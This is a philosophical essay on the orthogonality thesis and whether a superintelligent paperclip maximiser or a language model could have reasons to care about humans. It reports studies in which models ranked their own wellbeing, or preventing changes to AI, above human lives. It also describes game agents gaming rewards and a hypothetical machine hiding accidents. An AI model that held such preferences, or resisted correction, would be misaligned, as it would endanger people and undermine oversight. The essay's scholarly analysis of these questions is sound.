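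People do seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. Perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or perhaps people's goals depend on their reasoning in a way that machines' goals don't. The first explanation makes human final goals much simpler than they seem, since a hunger striker may care more about justice than about food. The second is more plausible, but whether it holds depends on how people build the machines.

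Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and ask where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they can end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. There might instead be a moderate number of end points. Designers could not then choose a machine's lasting goal freely, but they could try to start it on a path that ends at a good one.

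### Machines that know ethics and do not care

Peter Railton has suggested that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. As Dung explains, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, among other evidence. He thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an intelligent machine's responsiveness to moral features without damaging its responsiveness to evidence. Railton does not say that a superintelligence *must* be moral, so he can accept Bostrom's thesis as stated. But if he is right, an immoral superintelligence may be unlikely.

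Dung replies that this confuses moral understanding with moral motivation. A superintelligence might give better answers to ethical questions than anyone alive without wanting to act on them. This is a good reply if "responding" to someone's pain means noticing that it is morally relevant. If it means being motivated by the pain, Railton's suggestion is about motivation too, and we would need evidence about how machines learn to judge whether it is right.

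Dung argues that judgment internalism does not close the gap between understanding and motivation, though it seems to. A strong judgment internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could say all the right things about cruelty and be completely unmoved by them, but she denies that he sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong. Perhaps he uses the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, or perhaps he doesn't fully grasp the concept. She is making a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not predicting how clever people will behave. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, she could conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting."

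His argument creates a problem for anyone who claims that a superintelligence would both recognise moral reasons and be moved by them. If recognising a moral reason only requires getting the answer right, a superintelligence would probably recognise it but might not be moved by it. If recognition also requires being moved, a machine can answer ethical questions extremely well without recognising any moral reasons.

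An opponent might answer that a machine without sincere moral judgments would lack an important kind of understanding and so would not really be superintelligent. We could agree to use the word that way, but the machine could still outwit us, so the change in terminology would not remove the danger.

### What it would take for such a machine to be impossible

Armstrong sets moral realism aside as too contentious and argues directly that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, provided the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. If he is right, one of the four claims in the chain must be false of some possible agents, but his argument doesn't show which. In an earlier forum version of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*, he says he wants to push people who expect a superintelligence to be moral into arguing for that view instead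 of treating it as the default.

Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must say that for some goal, such as making paperclips, no efficient agent with that goal could exist in the real world. Armstrong points out that a society threatened with destruction unless it designed an intelligent machine with that goal would then have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Neither training nor evolution could produce such a machine. He also finds it hard to believe that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals, because designers with other goals would do everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator to suggest that getting better at chess would not lead a computer to start feeding the hungry.

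Another of his arguments concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. We could connect an Oracle to a machine that is no more intelligent than a human being and whose goal is to make paperclips. The second machine would ask the Oracle which available option would produce the most paperclips and choose it. Together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal. An opponent could reply that a real Oracle would recognise what its answers were for and refuse to give them. But then she has to say that nobody could build a system that predicts well and simply answers, which is a surprising thing to infer from a theory about reasons.

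Dung adds some evidence from existing systems. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and train a system to get as much of it as possible. The same methods work with many different rewards, including pointless ones. Systems that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points, although it did nothing to complete the game. But Dung cautions that only certain rewards may be able to train a system to handle a wide range of tasks in the real world, in which case great ability would place some limits on a machine's goals. It is also unclear whether systems trained in other ways have final goals at all.

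### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) argues that we cannot separate an agent's intelligence from its goals, even in theory. Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could run and that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. Bennett points out that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of an underlying abstract computer, which he treats as a kind of body, and that with the wrong body it can perform arbitrarily badly. He argues that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

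This is a problem for anyone who imagines a neutral intelligence that could be given any goal. But it gives us no reason to think that the bodies of intelligent machines would favour *moral* goals, and a designer who wanted paperclips could look for a body suited to making them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) returns to the chain in defending what it calls natural alignment, the view that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective moral values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper suggests that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and machines have a decent chance of agreeing about them. The comparison supports the claim that an AI would recognise moral truths, since a good enough calculator will get its sums right. It gives less support to the claim that the AI would be motivated by them,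 because nobody expects a truth of arithmetic to change what a calculator does with the answer. Perhaps the paper means that a genuine moral agent is motivated by moral truths by definition, but then the argument would not apply to a paperclip maximiser that is not a moral agent.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more cautious. He thinks that if some moral truths are universal, a machine with a developed capacity to reflect on its own principles could come to agree with us about some of them. He also distinguishes moral motivation, a desire or drive, from moral intention, a commitment to a course of action for a moral reason. A machine might form such an intention without any desire, in which case an opponent of orthogonality could explain how recognizing a moral truth leads to action without relying on judgment internalism. Lu suggests that a superintelligence could arrange its decision-making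 so that its moral intentions took priority over everything else.

But these are descriptions of a machine that already has what Lu calls its own ethics, which requires moral intention, among other conditions. He does not argue that every intelligent machine would have moral intention. His more useful point may be that philosophers developed their theories of moral judgment with human beings in mind. Internalists say that sincere judgment brings motivation with it. We know roughly what sincerity and motivation look like in a person, but we may not know what to look for in a machine.

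The most direct recent challenge to the orthogonality thesis is Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues, without appealing to reasons that bind every agent, that the thesis does not apply to large language models. These models learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and Heylighen thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone gives a model the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with something like "morally wrong", because people usually finish such sentences that way. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory, he thinks it will never propose using human bodies as raw material.

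Heylighen also thinks intelligence needs values of this kind to work. A chess player who tried to examine every possible game would have to consider about 30<sup>60</sup> sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess the possibilities are unlimited, so an agent has to ignore nearly all of them and attend to what is relevant. People, he says, do this through many different and partly conflicting values. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to narrow its search and would achieve very little.

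The argument about relevance proves less than he wants. An engineer who thinks a project is worthless can still tell which facts are relevant to completing it, and a machine might learn to do this from human experience without sharing human concerns. Yudkowsky's example of the aliens who pay for paperclips supports the same point, since we would not need to value paperclips to know that wire is more relevant to making them than the weather on Mars.

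His argument about training is more important, though he overstates it when he puts the probability of the murderous suggestion at zero. Human writing also contains threats, frauds and plans for murder, and a system can predict what a decent person would say without being disposed to act like one. As Dung notes, developers train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning, so the values in human writing are not the only influence on the finished system. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if every existing language model were kind.

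Still, Heylighen changes what an opponent of orthogonality has to defend. If people are likely to build superintelligent machines by training them on human writing, the opponent can argue that such machines will probably care about some of the things we care about, without first proving that the robber has a reason to put down his gun. But this argument depends on how people train the machines, and someone with other aims could train them differently.

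## Whether an AI without human motives could have a reason to care about humans

Suppose engineers build the agent Bostrom imagined, a very capable machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. While it is running a wire mill, a boiler bursts and scalds three workers. Does their pain give the machine a reason to help them?

Bostrom worked out some of the motives an AI would have even if it lacked human ones. Williams, Korsgaard, McDowell and Parfit built their theories for human beings, so we have to extend those theories to say whether such an AI could have a reason to care about humans.

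### Why the machine would send for a doctor

Williams's test starts from the machine's motivational set (S), which at first contains a single item:

- to make as many paperclips as possible

Bostrom argues that an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around later, so the machine has a reason to keep itself running even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. He calls aims like this convergent instrumental values, because they would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The mill also needs electricity, and the power station needs workers, who are slower when they are burned or frightened, so the machine has a reason to keep them safe and unafraid.

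Its S is now: paperclips, *staying in operation*, *a staffed power station*, *healthy workers*.

So the machine has an internal reason to send for a doctor. It may also have reasons to pay wages, keep promises and bargain with the union, but all of these depend on its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom notes that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, although most of them have reasons to do it. Similarly, the machine would look after its workers without having a drive to do so.

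We can tell this apart from caring about the workers by looking at cases in which their welfare no longer affects production.

| Situation | The machine's reasons | The reasons of someone who cares about the workers |
|---|---|---|
| A scalded worker could return in a month | A reason to treat her, if replacing her would cost more | A reason to treat her |
| She will never work again | None, unless the other workers would mind | The same reason as before |
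| A drug would keep injured people working at full speed, in agony | A reason to use it | A strong reason not to use it |
| Robots can now run the power station | No further reason to keep anyone alive | The same reasons as before |

The machine can imagine the burns in perfect detail, and may need to do so to predict when the worker will be back. But nothing in its S would make it respond to the picture as Ruth did when she pictured her brother alone in his flat. We also can't suspect it of a hidden concern, as we do with the patient who refuses his medicine, because we have stipulated that it wants only paperclips.

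A machine that wants only paperclips could come to have real concern for humans through the kind of deal for which Bostrom thought an agent might change its goals. Suppose the workers will come back only if the machine rewrites itself to care about them for their own sake, and they can check that it has done so. If the deal leads to more paperclips, sound deliberation will lead the machine to accept it, so it has an internal reason to become caring. But the workers' pain plays no part in this reasoning, which would be the same if they had demanded that the machine care about postage stamps. Their pain itself gives the machine a reason only after it has rewritten itself.

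### Whether it could see things differently

A machine that plans well might still be unable to step back from its goal and question it, like the animals in Korsgaard's argument. It would then have no reasons in her sense, so the workers' pain would give it none. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) proposes the Kantian condition that we can explain a machine's behaviour by the reasons it gives as well as by natural causes. A machine could perhaps meet this condition. The paperclip maker could easily report that it heated the wire because hot wire bends into paperclips. Korsgaard would also want it to be able to ask whether it should be making paperclips.

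If it can, her argument implies that the machine must value itself, and therefore the workers too. The robber could resist only the step from valuing himself to valuing other people, but the machine can resist the earlier step, to valuing itself. It looks after itself only for the sake of paperclips, and would melt itself down if that produced a few more, whereas people protect their interests because those interests are their own.

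McDowell would not expect the machine to reason its way to concern for the workers. On his view, whether it has a reason to care seems to depend on whether it could come to see their pain as a well-brought-up person does. Engineers might retrain it until it responded to burns as a good nurse does, and it might then report that the pain had been a reason all along. But McDowell described conversion as an intelligible change in what moves someone. If the engineers simply replace one goal with another, the change looks more like the effect of the drug in Ruth's tea. They could also retrain a caring machine to want only paperclips, and it might then claim, as Karl did, that its eyes were finally open.

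The simplest answer is Parfit's, that the machine has a reason to relieve the workers' pain whatever it wants, provided it can have reasons at all. We can't infer from Tom's toothache that the machine has this reason, because Tom's reason concerns his own future agony, and the machine may never feel any pain. Even if the machine has this reason, it may never act on it.

### What an unheeded reason predicts

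If Parfit is right and Williams is wrong, the machine has a reason to care about humans that it would otherwise lack, but it behaves just as it would without that reason. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. We might know what goal its designers managed to give it, know which human brain they copied to make it, or work out which means would serve almost any goal. None of these methods uses reasons that the machine ignores. An external reason would help us predict the machine's behaviour only if the machine recognised it and was moved by it, and then we would be relying on a fact about the machine's psychology.

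If Parfit is right, the workers can truly say that the machine had a reason to help them. But they would be unwise to conclude from this that it is safe to walk past the boilers.

Blaming the machine wouldn't help the workers much either. Williams thought blame could give the cruel husband a reason to change because he wants his sister's respect, but the machine doesn't want anybody's respect. If the workers' families shout at it, it learns that burning people causes trouble. It then has a reason either to repair the boilers or to hide the next accident, depending on which is cheaper.

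Arpaly's suggestion that we blame people for a lack of concern fits the machine's indifference better. A falling tree lacks concern too, so we would have to decide whether the machine has the relevant kind of character. It understands pain well enough to predict what burns do to people, which makes it more like the robber than the tree. We could perhaps condemn it as we condemn him, but without expecting it to be sorry. Its designers probably want other people's respect, so blame can influence them.

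### What language models choose

Nobody has built the paperclip maker, and language models, which learn from human writing and from further training as assistants, may be very different from it. Heylighen thinks they absorb human values but have no goals of their own, only goals that come from users' prompts. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a river that dries up does nothing about it, and he thinks models are like the river in this respect. If he is right, a model might have human-like dispositions but nothing that deserves to be called an S.

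Some experiments suggest that models do have stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, choosing the values that best fitted a model's answers to this formula:

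P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

The left side is the probability of choosing x over y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula would fit badly if a model's choices were haphazard, but it fitted better as models got larger. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

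Some of the preferences were alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paperclip maker's preferences would also be coherent. Coherence is some evidence that a model has an S, but it doesn't show whether that S includes any concern for people.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) doubted that a model has these preferences regardless of its task. They gave five models similar choices among 50 outcomes. Each model compared every pair of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. It could reason briefly before choosing.

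The rankings hardly changed from job to job, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also depended on the job. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In a related test that ranked countries, changing the job produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons for one model, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

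When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a school essay, its choices ranked preventing a change to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. This happened for two regions when it was working on a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

These shifts don't show that the models have no preferences. A person writing a video script may choose something for her viewers that she wouldn't choose for herself. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects. The same doubt applies to Mazeika's study. If a model chooses what it expects people to want in a school essay, it may do something similar when researchers ask for an "A" or a "B".

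Reasoning at greater length can also change which values a model favours. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models favour in short answers to dilemmas with those they favour in long answers containing five or ten arguments. Agreement between the two depended on the number of arguments requested and was higher in models with additional training on human values. Williams could accept some of this variation, since Ruth's wishes also changed as she thought about them. But he would want to know whether the extra arguments had improved the model's reasoning or merely made its answer longer.

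### A desire to chat

Philosophers disagree about whether such patterns of choice amount to desires. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts a generous standard from Daniel Dennett. Under this standard, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, and which town a fan should visit to see the wedding site. We could have predicted the answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine.

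Frankish thinks models have millions of beliefs like this but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives some text and has to produce a cooperative reply. He calls the models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a lot and want almost nothing. If he is right, a chatbot is more like the paperclip maker than its polite replies suggest. When a widow tells it about her husband's death, it has a reason to say something kind, because that is a good move in the game, but no reason to care how she is.

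His main argument is that people want to inform, warn or comfort one another because they are living, social creatures with needs, and a model has no needs. Williams's examples give some grounds for doubting that motives depend on needs. The patient has no motive to get what he needs, and Owen Wingrave's disgust at war seems to motivate him without serving any obvious need. So a model could lack needs and still have a subjective motivational set (S), though we would have to explain where its motives came from.

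Training is the obvious explanation for an AI's concern for people. Lu denies that a model's refusal to help with something harmful shows any moral intention of its own, because its developers imposed the constraint from outside. But the father who made his small son give back a toy also imposed a constraint from outside, and the boy's concern for other children eventually became his own. Lu's comparison of two game-playing programs suggests a way to tell when this has happened. People explained the success of the chess computer Deep Blue by the rules its designers gave it. AlphaGo found new ways of playing Go that human experts studied, so it was more natural to credit the program itself with some understanding of the game. We could ask whether a model's concern for people extends to cases its developers never thought of.

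Frankish was also writing about systems that only exchanged text, and he says that we attribute more desires to humans because their words fit into a great deal of other behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act, whose initial description gave it the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. Its conversations that day had little in common apart from this goal, and the party gradually took shape. On theories like Dennett's, that is good evidence of a desire. The desire came from the agent's instructions, but Williams's test concerns only what is in S, and people also take on projects because someone asked them to.

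In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the contents of each square from its internal states with an error rate of 1.7%. Desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for these, which comes largely from games, is suggestive but not decisive. They also mention that our concepts of belief and desire may have no definite application to systems so unlike us.

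Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If so, the words "I care about people" in a model's output don't state what the model wants. But this doesn't undermine the preference studies, because choices can reveal a preference without meaning anything, as when a dog always goes to the same bowl of food.

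If we accept a standard like Dennett's, the best candidate for an S is the broad order that stayed the same through every change of job, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. A model with these dispositions would have an internal reason to send the scalded workers to a doctor, even if it gained nothing by doing so. We can't tell from the studies whether it would act for the workers' sake or because people expect that of a helpful assistant.

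The finer rankings are too unstable to give a model a single definite S. Frankish mentions that we might treat each chat session as a separate agent, in which case each session could have its own S. A session about a school essay and one about a video script would then probably both have a reason to help the workers, but their reasons might differ in a choice between saving a stranger and preventing a change to an AI.
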